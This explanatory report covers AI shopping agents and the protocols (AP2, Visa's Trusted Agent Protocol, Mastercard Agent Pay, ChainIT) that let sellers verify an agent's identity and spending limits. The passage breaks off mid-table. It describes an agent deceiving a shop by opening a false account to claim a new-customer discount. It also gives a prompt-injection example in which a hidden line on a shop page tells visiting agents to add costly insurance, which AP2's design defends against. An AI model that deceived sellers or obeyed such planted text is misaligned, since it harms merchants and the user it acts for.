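# Will trading partners require AI agents to carry verifiable limits?

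## Buying through a software agent, and what a seller may want to know

An AI shopping agent is a program, built on a language model, that looks for goods, compares offers and pays on behalf of a person or firm, called its *principal*. The other party to the deal is the agent's *counterparty*, usually a merchant but sometimes a marketplace, a payment network, a trading firm or another agent. Such agents reached a mass market in 2026. Payment companies have published protocols that let an agent prove who sent it and what it may spend, but it is not yet clear whether counterparties will refuse to deal with agents that lack this proof. If they do refuse, that might favor agents built to keep within limits over agents that pursue their goal by any available means, or it might give neither kind an advantage.

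Today's shopping agents mostly pay through the card system, which already has a way for sellers to take money from strangers.

### One card purchase

Suppose Anna buys a pair of boots for $140 from an online shop. She types in her card number, and the shop sends it and the amount to the bank or processor that handles its card payments (the *acquirer*). The acquirer sends a request over a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the *issuer*, the bank that gave Anna the card. The issuer checks that the card is valid, that Anna has the money or the credit, and that the purchase does not look like fraud. It then approves or declines, usually within a second or two. The issuer pays only later, often after a day or more, and the acquirer credits the shop with the price less fees.

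Anna can still dispute the purchase. If she tells the issuer that she never placed the order, or that the boots never came, the issuer can reverse the payment, which is called a *chargeback*. The shop may contest it with evidence, such as a delivery record or a log of Anna signing in. If the shop loses the dispute, it loses the money and usually the boots, and it pays a fee. An approved payment therefore gives the shop only limited protection, and evidence of who ordered the goods can save it money.

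A *payment token* is a substitute for a card number. The card network keeps the table that links the token to the real card, and it can restrict the token to one merchant, one agent or one amount, so a thief who copies it gains little.

To make a *digital signature*, the signer's software uses a message and a secret number, the private key, to compute a short string. The signer gives out a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature against the message. The check succeeds only if the signature came from that private key and the message has not changed at all since. For example, when Anna uses a passkey on her phone, her fingerprint unlocks the private key and the phone signs a request from her bank. A valid signature shows only that whoever controlled the key signed exactly this message. Anna may have misread it, or someone else may have had her phone.

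### What changes when an agent does the buying

Now Anna tells an agent to find her waterproof boots for under $150, to arrive by Friday. The agent reads the shops' pages, picks a pair and fills in the checkout form. Stripe, the payments company behind several of these agents' wallets, says "Ecommerce was built for people." When an agent does the buying, merchants can no longer take some things for granted.

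Fraud screening immediately becomes less reliable when agents do the buying. Shops look for signs of a human customer, such as a familiar device or a normal rhythm of typing and clicking, and an honest agent shows none of them. Muse, the agent Meta launched in September 2026, runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Merchants have tuned their filters for years against automated traffic, so those filters are likely to treat a program in a data center as traffic to block.

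Card details also become weaker evidence of what the buyer wants. When Anna clicked "pay" herself, she had seen the boots and the total, but her agent may have shown her neither. Correct card details now prove only that the order has some connection with Anna, not that she wanted these boots. Disputes get harder for the same reason. The card system can sort complaints such as "I never ordered this" and "it never arrived", but "my agent ordered the wrong pair" doesn't fit either category well.

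David Birch, a commentator on payments and digital identity, says the merchant's problem is knowing who placed an order. Merchants once needed to check only that the buyer was who they claimed to be and that the card was theirs. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, Birch (2026) argues that merchants must now know which agent is ordering, whom it acts for, and whether that person told it to place the order. He thinks merchants who cannot establish all three cannot manage fraud or disputes. That probably overstates the present situation, since merchants already take agents' orders on much less information.

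They can do so because much of the old system still works. The issuer still approves or declines, and a token still works when software presents it. Muse relies mostly on Link, Stripe's consumer wallet. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link, Muse can pay with the user's saved payment method. For other shops, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. In both cases the user approves the total in the chat, and Muse never sees the underlying card details. This is an *external limit*, meaning one that someone other than the agent checks and enforces. Even if Muse misunderstood Anna or malfunctioned, it could not spend the virtual card on something else. But this mainly protects Anna, since a shop cannot tell from a valid card number what she asked for.

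Access to accounts is controlled more crudely than payments. The website of the Personal Agent Protocol, a draft standard for dealings between people's agents and companies, describes the present choice as all or nothing. A company can shut agents out, or it can end up with an agent that logs in as the customer and has all the customer's powers. Companies try to detect agents that are trying to avoid detection. The protocol's backers have a product to promote, but the description is fair as far as it goes, because a password doesn't show how much of her power Anna meant to hand over.

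### Why people who deal with agents ask for papers

Merchants who dealt with brokers, buyers and stewards faced the same legal risk for centuries before software. After a supplier made a deal with an agent, the principal could deny having authorized it. If the principal is right, the supplier generally has no contract with the principal, only a claim against an agent who may have no money.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (American Law Institute, 2006) sets out the two main kinds of authority that American courts work with. An agent has *actual authority* to take an action when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done toward it, that the principal wants it to take that action. It has *apparent authority* when a third party reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did.

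Suppose a firm has let an employee order from one supplier for five years, then privately limits her orders to $1,000. She orders goods for $3,000. She has no actual authority for that order, but the firm is probably bound, because its own conduct gave the supplier good reason to think she could order as before. If a stranger calls the supplier and says "I buy for that firm", that claim by itself doesn't create apparent authority, because an agent's word alone never does. This is why a seller may want evidence of authority that comes from the principal.

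The classic proof of an agent's authority is a *power of attorney*, a document in which the principal names an agent and lists what the agent may do. A bank will want to read it before letting a daughter sell her father's shares, because the document moves risk off the bank. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006, which many American states have adopted, a bank that accepts the document in good faith may rely on it if the father acknowledged his signature before a notary, even if the document later proves to be void or out of date.

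The *Restatement*'s commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so Anna's shopping agent is not an "agent" in the legal sense. But the seller faces much the same difficulty as with a legal agent. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) describes a supplier that receives a purchase order from a firm's procurement agent and cannot tell whether the agent is legitimate, acting within its limits, or impersonating a real buyer. The closest equivalent to a power of attorney here is a *mandate*, a digitally signed record of what a principal has authorized an agent to buy or pay. Protocols such as Google's AP2 set the format for mandates.

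### Identity, authority and behavior

"Proof" can mean several things in this debate, and people who argue about whether sellers will demand it are often arguing about different ones.

A counterparty may want to know the agent's *identity*, meaning which agent it is, who operates it and whom it acts for. The industry calls such checks *know your agent* (KYA), after the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. A signature from a key that a trusted body has registered can supply much of this information, but a chain of credentials is only as reliable as its origin. Birch points out that even a perfectly signed credential identifies nobody if it leads back to a shell company.

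*Scoped authority* is permission restricted by amount, merchant, item, time or number of uses. Anna's instruction, for example, limits the agent to one pair of waterproof boots, for at most $150, by Friday. Scoped authority is the easiest assurance to automate because someone other than the agent can compare each term with the order. It can also exist without identity, since a prepaid token good for $50 at one shop limits whoever holds it.

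The third assurance, a *behavioral guarantee*, is much harder to supply. It concerns how the agent acts in general, for example that it does not lie to sellers or open accounts under false names. No single order can demonstrate this, so a seller would have to rely on tests of the agent, its record, continued monitoring, or an operator's promise to pay if the agent misbehaves.

KYA proposals sometimes run these together. PYMNTS relays one from Johnny Ayers, the chief executive of the identity company Socure, who wants counterparties to establish what an agent is and what it may do, to keep it accountable for every action, and to monitor its behavior against "approved parameters". Everything hangs on the parameters. If they are amounts and merchants, the monitoring enforces scoped authority over a longer period. Only if they cover things like honesty does it begin to amount to a behavioral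 guarantee. (Ayers also sells identity checks, so it is no surprise that he finds a shortage of them.)

### Two agents and a discount

The difference between limiting a purchase and limiting an agent is clearest when two agents have the same permission but use it differently.

Suppose the boots Anna would like best cost $170 at a shop that takes 15 percent off a customer's first order. Anna has already used that discount. The shop also sells a slightly worse pair for $148. A *flexible maximizer* is an agent that takes whichever available act it expects to serve its goal best, with no act ruled out in advance. A second account under another email address would bring the better boots down to $144.50, so it opens one, declares Anna a new customer and buys the better boots. A *bounded agent* rules out certain acts before it compares the rest. If misrepresenting the customer is one of those acts,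 it doesn't consider opening the false account, and it buys the $148 pair.

Let *A* be the set of acts open to an agent, *F* the acts the bounded agent has ruled out, and *V(a)* how well an agent expects act *a* to serve the goal. The flexible maximizer chooses the *a* in *A* with the highest *V(a)*. The bounded agent does the same within *A* minus *F*. They choose differently only when the best act in *A* is in *F*, which is presumably not the case on most shopping trips. An external limit instead removes acts from *A*, whatever the agent's design.

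Both of Anna's possible purchases are boots, under $150, from the same shop. A mandate with those terms covers either one, so the issuer would have no reason to decline. The shop would rather have dealt with the bounded agent. Anna might prefer the flexible maximizer if she doesn't mind its methods, since it got her better boots for $3.50 less. The two types can also be hard to tell apart by their behavior. If the shop cancels duplicate accounts often enough, the flexible maximizer will buy the $148 pair too, because the trick is no longer worthwhile. The receipt would then look the same for both agents, even though only the flexible maximizer's choice depends on the shop's vigilance. Shopping agents now on sale are all mixtures of the two types.

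### How much agents buy

The best-documented case is Muse. On Meta's earnings call of October 21, 2026, Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent since September 8, and that a quarter of them used it daily. He said shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, also reports that Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week. These are Meta's own figures, given to investors, and they omit the number of purchases, so nobody can calculate total sales from them.

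The average at least has some outside support. Forter, a fraud-prevention firm that tracks completed orders at its client merchants, put the average agent order at $229 in the week of Black Friday, against roughly $100 for a direct purchase. *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports those figures and Forter's finding that Muse placed 53 percent of agents' orders, which were running at 115 times the level of a year before. That growth is startling, but it started from a very low base, and 53 percent of agents' orders may be a small part of all orders. In September, when Muse reached the top of Apple's App Store, the retail analyst Neil Saunders would not call it a tipping point (CBS News, *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit, as AI commerce starts*). Three months of growth have weakened his judgment but have not quite overturned it.

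The evidence from Europe is more about whether agent purchases work than about how many there are. Visa (2026) announced on July 2 that agents had completed live purchases on the websites of independent merchants, including the travel company lastminute.com and the retailer Frasers, with cards from over 30 European issuers. Earlier trials had used controlled storefronts. The cardholder authenticated every purchase with a passkey, in line with European rules on customer authentication. Visa did not disclose the number or value of the purchases, and Alessandro Petazzi, the chief executive of lastminute.com, referred to a pilot and to "early days".

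Cyprus Mail's *Visa expands Agentic Ready to help scale trusted AI commerce across Europe* (2026) reports that Visa extended the program to merchants, payment providers and acquirers in November. According to Hesse's *Visa bereitet den Einkauf ohne menschlichen Käufer vor* (2026), more than 85 companies had joined by the end of the month, and more than 40 European institutions were taking part in what had been mainly a program for banks. These figures count firms that are getting ready, so they don't show how many people buy this way.

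Most of this activity consists of agents using websites that merchants built for people. Trade between a buying agent and a selling agent is still rare. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects the market "ultimately" to move away from agents that navigate every site like a human, though she expects uneven adoption among businesses that fear losing their customer relationships. The Personal Agent Protocol, one attempt to bring about this change, would let a personal agent talk directly to a company's own agent. Its developers include Meta, the customer-service company Sierra, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). The protocol is at version 0.1, its examples use fictional companies, and it leaves payments to later extensions.

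Predictions fall into roughly four positions. Some people expect payment networks to require registered agents and signed mandates for payment, much as they already set the terms on which shops take cards. Skeptics reply that agents will keep trading without showing a mandate, because merchants want the sale and existing ways of paying work. Others expect mandates to spread but think they limit only the payment, so an agent with a valid mandate can still be a flexible maximizer. And some predict that sellers will ask for guarantees about behavior itself, which would give bounded agents an advantage that no spending limit can provide.

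## How a signed spending mandate works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on September 16, 2025. It sets out what a mandate contains, who signs it and who has to check it. More than 60 merchants and financial institutions backed the launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Agent Payments Protocol provides a framework for AI* (2025). PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* lists American Express, Mastercard, PayPal and Etsy among them. Backing a launch requires little commitment, and the count doesn't show how many of these firms accept mandates.

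The first version had three kinds of mandate. An intent mandate recorded what the user had asked for, a cart mandate recorded approval of the final basket, and a payment mandate covered the payment. Loeb & Loeb's *The Rise of Agentic Commerce* (2025) explains that a user who expected to be away could set limits on price and timing in advance and let the agent buy within them.

Version 0.2 has two kinds of mandate. A *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A *payment mandate* covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that move the money. Either kind can be *open*, which means it states limits before anyone has chosen a purchase, or *closed*, which means it authorizes one specific purchase. Roughly, the old intent and cart mandates have become the open and closed stages of the checkout mandate, and the payment mandate now has an open stage too.

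Google released version 0.2 of AP2 on April 28, 2026, and the same day donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents the transfer as a way to keep AP2 independent of any one platform. The FIDO Alliance (2026) describes AP2 as a contribution that its payments working group will review and develop further, so the eventual standard may differ from version 0.2. The group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, will also work on Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a format for evidence of what a user approved.

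### Five roles and a suspect

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles. The *shopping agent* finds the goods, assembles the order and presents the mandates. The *trusted surface* is the screen where the user reads and consents to the terms. The *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases a payment token if the payment mandate passes its checks. The *merchant* prices and fulfills the order, and the *merchant payment processor* carries out the payment. The card network may also check the payment mandate.

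One company can play several of these roles. The firm behind Anna's agent could also supply the consent screen and the wallet, and a large shop could process its own payments.

*Prompt injection* is text that someone places where an agent will read it, in order to change what the agent does. For example, a shop's page might contain a hidden line instructing every visiting agent to add the most expensive insurance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and so treats every agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker. AP2 is therefore designed to keep Anna's agent from spending outside the terms she signed, even if the hidden line misleads it.

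For this reason, no language model may run the trusted surface. If one did, a hijacked model could show Anna a limit of $150 while she was signing for $1,500. The checks on mandates must also run in *deterministic code*, meaning ordinary software that applies the same fixed rules regardless of what anyone says to it. A merchant may use a language model to negotiate with Anna's agent, and a payment processor may use one too, but neither may let the model decide whether a mandate is valid.

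The process is still vulnerable at the start, because the shopping agent that drafts the mandates could be the attacker they are supposed to restrain. Anna's protection at that point is to read what is on the screen before she approves it.

AP2 offers two ways to sign a mandate. In the first, Anna already has a digital credential from a bank or another issuer, and her wallet signs the mandate with the credential's key. A shop that trusts the issuer can check the signature without knowing anything about the agent, and Anna can use the same credential with many agents. In the second, the agent's provider shows Anna its own consent screen and then signs with its own key, which it must prevent the agent from accessing.

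The provider's signature is simpler to arrange, but each shop has to decide which providers to trust. It is also weaker evidence of the agent's authority, because it is a promise by the agent's maker that Anna consented, whereas a signature from Anna's own credential comes from Anna, the principal.

### A purchase while the user is away

If Anna is looking at the finished order, she can approve the closed mandates herself, but according to AP2, an ordinary web checkout would often work just as well. Mandates are most useful when she isn't there to review the order.

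Suppose that on Monday Anna asks her agent for waterproof boots by Friday, for at most $150. The agent repeats back its interpretation of her request, drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate, and passes them to the trusted surface. Anna reads the terms there and approves them with her fingerprint. The surface then signs both mandates, and Anna goes to work.

Both open mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the matching private key. The mandates should also expire as soon as the task allows. The samples in the documentation last one hour.

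The documents refer to each other by *hash*, a short string that software computes from a document and that changes if the document changes. Anna's open payment mandate contains the hash of her open checkout mandate. This ties the $150 limit to the boots, so the agent cannot use it for a different shopping list.

The agent now picks a pair and goes to the checkout. The shop draws up an order with the items, prices and total, and signs it. Because the order is signed, the agent can't alter the price on the way to the wallet, and the shop can't easily deny having quoted it.

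Next, the agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this one order and signs them with its own key. Each contains the hash of the shop's signed checkout and the hash of the open mandate that Anna approved. Whoever receives the mandates can trace the order for this particular pair of boots back to Anna's approval.

Several parties then check the chain:

1. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider. The provider verifies the signatures, tests the payment against Anna's limits and returns a payment token, sometimes after consulting the card network.
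2. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop verifies the signatures, confirms that the hash matches the latest version of its own checkout, and tests the order against Anna's terms. If everything passes, it starts the payment.
3. The shop's payment processor confirms that the token covers this checkout and no other. The charge then goes to Anna's issuer as usual.

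Everyone who accepts or rejects a mandate must return a signed *receipt*. The shop's receipt covers the order, and the processor's covers the payment. Each contains a hash of the closed mandate it was issued for, so the agent can't pass off a receipt for the boots as one for something else.

Receipts also help to prevent double spending. With one open mandate for one pair of boots, a confused agent could sign closed mandates at two shops and buy two pairs. AP2 therefore forbids an agent to try again until it holds a receipt rejecting its previous attempt. But this rule relies on the agent to obey it, and mandates are meant to limit agents that might not obey. To address this, AP2 suggests keeping the agent's key behind deterministic code that inspects each closed mandate before signing it. Credential providers, networks and processors may also reject overlapping mandates, but the protocol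 doesn't require them to.

### What a user can limit

Version 0.2 defines ten constraints. Two belong to the checkout mandate and eight to the payment mandate.

| Constraint | Mandate | What the checker tests |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | Checkout | The shop is on the user's list |
| Line items | Checkout | The basket matches the listed products and quantities |
| Allowed payees | Payment | The party receiving the money is on the list |
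| Payment instruments | Payment | The agent is using a listed card or account |
| Payment initiation providers | Payment | A listed company is starting the payment |
| Amount range | Payment | This payment lies between the minimum and the maximum, in the right currency |
| Budget | Payment | This payment plus all earlier ones stays within a total |
| Recurrence | Payment | Enough time has passed since the last use, and uses remain |
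| Execution date | Payment | The payment date falls within the window |
| Reference | Payment | The order falls under the linked open checkout mandate |

When a mandate allows recurring payments, the budget caps their total. Suppose Anna lets her agent buy dog food every month, up to 12 times, with a budget of $600. The checker adds each new payment to what the agent has already spent under that mandate. After eleven payments of $52, the total is $572. A twelfth would bring it to $624, so it fails even though one use remains. Somebody has to keep the running total, because the signed mandate contains only the limit.

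"Waterproof boots" cannot appear in the table because the line-items constraint consists of product identifiers. Before Anna leaves, the agent has to turn her request into a list of particular boots. If it lists a pair that leaks, every later check will still pass, because the protocol can only confirm that an order matches the list. Only Anna checks whether the list matches what she meant.

Matching a basket to the list takes care when one product could satisfy two requirements. Suppose Anna wants two pairs, one that must be the Fell model and one that can be either the Fell or the Tarn. The basket contains one of each. If the software assigns the Fell to the flexible requirement, only the Tarn is left for the strict one, and the software wrongly refuses the order.

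The documentation suggests treating this as a *maximum-flow problem*. The software draws a line from each requirement to every item that could satisfy it, then finds the largest quantity it can match along those lines without using any item twice. The order passes when

*matched quantity = quantity required = quantity in the basket.*

Here all three are 2. The last equality also prevents a shop from adding unrequested items. If a shop adds a $1 pair of laces to a $148 order for boots, the order fails, even though the $149 total is within Anna's limit.

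Firms can define further constraints by publishing a unique name, a data format and a method of evaluation. If a checker doesn't recognize a constraint, it must treat that constraint as failing. This is safe, but a new kind of limit therefore works only where the other side has installed it.

### Three orders for the same boots

Suppose Anna's open checkout mandate allows one pair, either the Tarn or the Fell, from either of two shops. Her open payment mandate allows up to $150 on one card, with payment by Wednesday.

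The agent finds the Tarn for $139 plus $9 for delivery. The credential provider compares the $148 total with the $150 maximum, checks the payee, card and date, and releases a token. The shop sees that it is on the list and that the basket contains one permitted pair. The order goes through, and Anna learns about it at lunch.

Now suppose the agent had chosen the Fell, at $144 plus $9 for delivery. The shop would have no complaint, since it is the right shop and the basket contains one pair of the right boots. But the total is $153, so the credential provider refuses to release a token and returns a signed receipt with the error `invalid_mandate`. That error is final for this order. The rejection does free the agent to go back and buy the Tarn instead. (An agent with a well-guarded key would have caught the problem before signing.)

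The third order tests whether the boots will arrive by Friday. AP2's execution date limits when the agent pays, but none of the ten constraints covers when the boots arrive. Suppose Anna's wallet company has defined a "deliver by" constraint, and the trusted surface included it in her open checkout mandate. The agent again orders the Tarn for $148. The credential provider has no objection, but the shop's software doesn't recognize this constraint and can't evaluate it.

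The shop returns `unresolved_constraint`, so a person can settle the matter. The agent brings Anna back to the trusted surface, where she sees the finished order with its delivery estimate and approves the closed mandates herself. A shop can also require this when a request is too vague to fill with confidence. This fallback is sensible for boots, but Anna may miss concert tickets that sell out in a minute. Such tickets are one of the cases Google had in mind for purchases in the user's absence.

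Anna's $150 limit is in the payment mandate. The checkout mandate, which goes to the shop, contains no maximum price because the shop's job is to check the boots and the merchant list. Anna therefore doesn't have to tell the seller how much she is prepared to pay.

The agent can also limit what shops learn about Anna's other plans. It reveals only the entries that a checker needs, and the rest appear as hashes. Each of the two shops can confirm that it is on the list without learning the other's name. The trusted surface may add dummy hashes so that a shop can't tell how many rivals are on the list.

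AP2 does not require the merchant to see Anna's budget, but it does not guarantee that the budget stays hidden. A merchant that acts as its own payment processor receives the payment mandate directly. When merchants use AP2 through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a broader standard that covers a purchase from catalog to order, the payment mandate is inside a token that the merchant passes to its processor. Whether the merchant can read the limit then depends on how the wallet has packaged the token.

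### What the protocol leaves to others

AP2's mandates are meant to limit what an agent is authorized to do, even when nobody has reason to trust it. Merchants may still prefer to deal only with agents they know, but AP2 leaves identifying them to the surrounding commerce protocol.

Version 0.2 also leaves out delegation between agents. If Anna's agent hires a specialist agent to find the boots, it has no way to hand over part of her mandate. AP2 describes such delegation as conceptually possible but outside the current specification.

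AP2 only partly covers disputes. Suppose Anna tells her bank that she never ordered the boots. The shop can produce the checkout mandate and receipt, the payment companies can produce the payment mandate and receipt, and the shared hashes show that all four documents concern the same order. This is much better evidence than a card number and a delivery address. But AP2 doesn't settle who bears the loss, how long anyone must keep the records, or how a bank should request them. Those rules would have to come from the card networks or the law.

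The requirements marked "MUST" in the AP2 specification apply only to those who adopt the protocol. For example, a merchant using AP2 must receive a checkout mandate before completing an order, but a merchant that hasn't adopted it breaks no rule by ignoring this requirement. The protocol also has an error code, `mandates_not_supported`, for a checker that can't handle mandates, and an agent that receives it may fall back to an ordinary checkout.

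UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* requires mandates only if both the shop and the agent's platform include them in their published lists of supported features. The shop must then sign its checkout and reject any order that arrives without a mandate, and neither side may switch back to an unprotected checkout during that session. A platform can avoid mandates by leaving them off its list, and it will lose sales only at shops that have independently decided to turn such platforms away.

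Software that follows the protocol is also at an early stage. Google's sample agents run against mock payment companies. Google's "agentic checkout" feature buys directly on a store's website. According to the documentation, AP2 will become critical "in the near future", once users actually delegate purchases.

Version 0.2 also contains inconsistencies. It defines the amount range in whole cents, but the accompanying example has a maximum of 100.50, which in cents is about one dollar. UCP points out another inconsistency, about which signature algorithms a merchant may use. Such errors are common in drafts, but two companies that resolve them differently will reject each other's valid mandates.

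Adoption may stay patchy even after the draft matures. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, warns that without coordination, protocols will diverge in how they represent consent and constraints. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will. FIDO has an obvious interest in coordination, but the two views are consistent. A seller that wants proof from every agent may have to read several kinds of proof.

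### When the principal is a firm

A consumer can usually authorize her own spending. A supplier selling to a firm has a harder problem, because a finance director's genuine signature doesn't show that the firm lets her approve this payment, or that her authority is still current. AP2 deals with outdated authority mainly by making mandates expire quickly, which suits a one-time purchase better than a procurement agent that works all year.

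*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking each payment against the firm's own record of who may do what. All five authors are executives of ChainIT, the company that sells the system. Each new payment must pass under the current version of the record, and auditors can consult earlier versions to see what an agent was allowed to do at the time.

In one example, Jane, the finance director of a company called Acme, may approve payments of up to $100,000, but those above $25,000 need a second approver. She delegates to a procurement agent the power to pay approved cloud-services vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent may not delegate this power further.

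The agent can only propose a payment. Deterministic software then checks that the payment meets all ten conditions. Among other things, the agent must be the one Acme registered, the firm's record must permit the payment, enough of the monthly limit must remain, and any human approvals must be complete. If the payment passes, the system issues a credential that works once, for that exact payment. Just before the money moves, software at the payment boundary recomputes a hash from the actual instruction and compares it with the approved hash. If someone has changed the bank account since approval, the hashes differ and the payment stops.

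A routine invoice for $3,800 goes through without anyone at Acme reviewing it. Later, two proposals for $4,000 each arrive at the same moment, with only $5,000 left in the month's allowance. A system that checked both against the same balance would pay both. ChainIT's system sets money aside before it issues a credential, so one proposal gets its $4,000 and the other fails. AP2 calculates the budget the same way but doesn't reserve the money first, though separate work cited by Blackburn and colleagues adds stricter single-use checks to AP2.

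The agent can't pay a new vendor $50,000 on its own, so the proposal goes to Jane and a second approver, who must approve the exact payment. Their approval covers only that payment, and the agent's limits remain $5,000 and $25,000 afterward.

The system also has to know how old its information is. It accepts a saved snapshot of the record only if

*age of snapshot ≤ the smaller of the limit for this level of risk and the limit in the firm's policy.*

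If Acme's policy allows snapshots up to ten minutes old but the level of risk allows only two minutes, the system must replace a five-minute-old snapshot with a new one. For the riskiest payments, such as those to a new payee, it always checks the live record.

Unlike an AP2 mandate alone, this would give a supplier or bank evidence that the firm backs the agent at the moment of payment. But it adds an intermediary, because whoever relies on the evidence has to trust ChainIT's keys and status service. Existing bank and card systems don't generally accept ChainIT's credentials, so an adapter has to enforce them before the payment enters those systems. Acme is an illustration rather than a customer, so it can't show how often a real firm's records would be current enough to rely on.

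According to the paper, the system does not eliminate the risk that an authorized person is deceived about an invoice, or that someone takes over a legitimate agent while it can still use its key. Acme's agent has a similar weakness. If an approved vendor bills $3,800 for services it never delivered, and the agent accepts the invoice as genuine, Acme pays because the vendor, amount and monthly total all pass the checks.

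## The case that payment networks will require registered agents and mandates

A shop that ignores AP2 breaks no rule and probably loses few sales. That would change if Visa or Mastercard refused payments from agents without registration and a mandate, because few online shops can do without cards. People who expect such a requirement point out that a handful of networks carry most card payments, so a condition they set would reach nearly every merchant without anyone having to persuade each one. Visa alone carried $15.2 trillion of payments in the year to September 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.

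The networks also offer to vet agents, which merchants can't easily do alone. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) says merchants now face an "impossible" choice between blocking agents and losing their orders, or letting unknown agents in and accepting the risk. A small shop can't vet every agent developer, but a network could do it once and publish the result. Fourez (2026) makes a similar case for Mastercard in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, arguing that as agents become more independent, trust "must be proven" rather than implied.

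Banks have their own reasons to want this proof. Zhuoqun Bian of Ant Digital Technologies says in *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) that financial firms will have to ask who an agent belongs to and who authorized it. According to an International Monetary Fund note that Gordon cites, payment systems depend on predictable rules and clear accountability, but an agent may respond differently when given the same prompt twice.

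Payment networks have vetted newcomers before, when they certified the firms that request payment tokens. Brice van de Walle, a Mastercard executive, says the company modeled its KYA checks on that process. He also says 99 percent of issuers could already support tokens for agents in April 2026 (Vorniceanu, 2026, *Strategic talks*), so most of what a requirement would need from banks is in place. Merchants are further behind, and Mastercard expected broad adoption to take another two to three years. Networks have, however, changed merchants' habits before by changing who pays for fraud.

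### How a shop recognizes a registered agent

Visa (2025) released the Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, on October 14, 2025. Whenever Anna's agent opens a page, it sends the shop's server a *request*, a few lines of text that identify the page and describe the sender. Any program can describe itself as a well-known agent, so the description doesn't prove who sent the request. Under Visa's protocol, the agent also signs the request.

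The signature covers the shop's domain and the specific page. The agent also sends the signature's start and expiry times, an identifier for its public key, the name of the signature algorithm, and a *nonce*, a string it uses only once. A tag shows whether the agent intends to browse or to pay.

The agent's developer must first register with Visa, which vets the agent and lists its public key in a directory. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* how Cloudflare then checks a request on the shop's behalf. It reads the key identifier and fetches the matching key from Visa's directory, unless it already has a copy. It confirms that the signature is current, the nonce is new and the tag is valid. Finally, it reconstructs the exact text that the agent should have signed and tests the signature against it.

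If a thief copies a signed request for the Tarn boots page and sends it to the Fell page, the reconstructed text is different and the signature check fails. If he sends it to the original page, Cloudflare has already seen the nonce and rejects the copy.

The agent can also tell the shop whether Anna has an account there and, if she consents, share her email address or loyalty number. It may add payment details in the form the shop prefers.

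A valid signature shows that someone with a key on Visa's list recently signed this request for this page. Visa also says the merchant can verify that the agent "has the user's permission to act", but the signature can't show this because the agent makes it with its own key, not Anna's. The shop relies on the agent's operator and Visa's vetting to establish that she gave permission. The signature is good evidence of identity but contains nothing about waterproof boots or $150.

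Merchants can ignore the protocol, but Cloudflare's role suggests how they could come to require registration without any rule from Visa. Lohe and Allen describe a planned Cloudflare setting that would let site owners admit every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard while keeping their other bot defenses. If many shops turned it on and blocked other automated traffic, unregistered agents could not reach their checkouts.

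### Tokens that only registered agents receive

Mastercard says on the product page for its Agent Pay program that "Only registered agents can transact". When it launched the program in April 2025, Mastercard (2025) said that agents would have to register and pass verification before they could pay.

Agent Pay uses *Agentic Tokens*, payment tokens for purchases by agents. Anna confirms her identity to the company behind her agent and authorizes the agent to buy. That company requests a token from the network, and the agent enters it at the checkout. The token looks like an ordinary card number, so the shop doesn't have to change its checkout form. The issuer can see that an agent made the purchase.

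An agent needs certification to get tokens. Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, lists what the networks look for. The agent must authenticate the consumer and obtain explicit authorization, never handle raw card numbers, follow privacy rules, and accurately record what the consumer asked for. It also must not pay with a card that Anna has saved at the shop, even when it logs in to her account, because her issuer couldn't recognize the purchase as an agent's. Mastercard leaves it to agents to follow this last rule and doesn't require merchants to do anything about it.

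In the same guide, however, Mastercard says that open-source agents that consumers run for themselves, such as OpenClaw, will have no network credentials. It advises merchants to "avoid blocking agents solely because they lack scheme registration" and to apply the checks they use for any online card purchase instead. An agent therefore needs registration to receive an Agentic Token but not to pay with a Mastercard, so OpenClaw can still type in Anna's card number.

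Mastercard isn't entirely consistent about this. On another page, it promotes its framework for accepting agents as a way to let approved agents through "while blocking untrusted traffic". Under the merchant guide, shops can block unsigned requests, challenge them, or allow and log them.

An unregistered agent may still struggle to pay. One of the ordinary checks is *3-D Secure*, which lets the issuer ask the cardholder to confirm a purchase, for example with a one-time code. An agent typically can't complete this challenge. Mastercard tells merchants to skip 3-D Secure for agents they have verified, but to keep using it for others. Anna would then have to be available whenever her unregistered agent met a challenge, which she sent the agent to avoid. This friction is a more plausible route to near-universal registration than an outright ban.

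### A record of what the user approved

Registration doesn't settle what Anna asked for. For that, Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and published it in March 2026 as draft 0.1. In Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), one example is a user who wants a racket and some balls for under $300 from Tennis Warehouse and lets the agent choose. The record of such a purchase has three layers, and the agent splits the last one in two:

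| Part of the record | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
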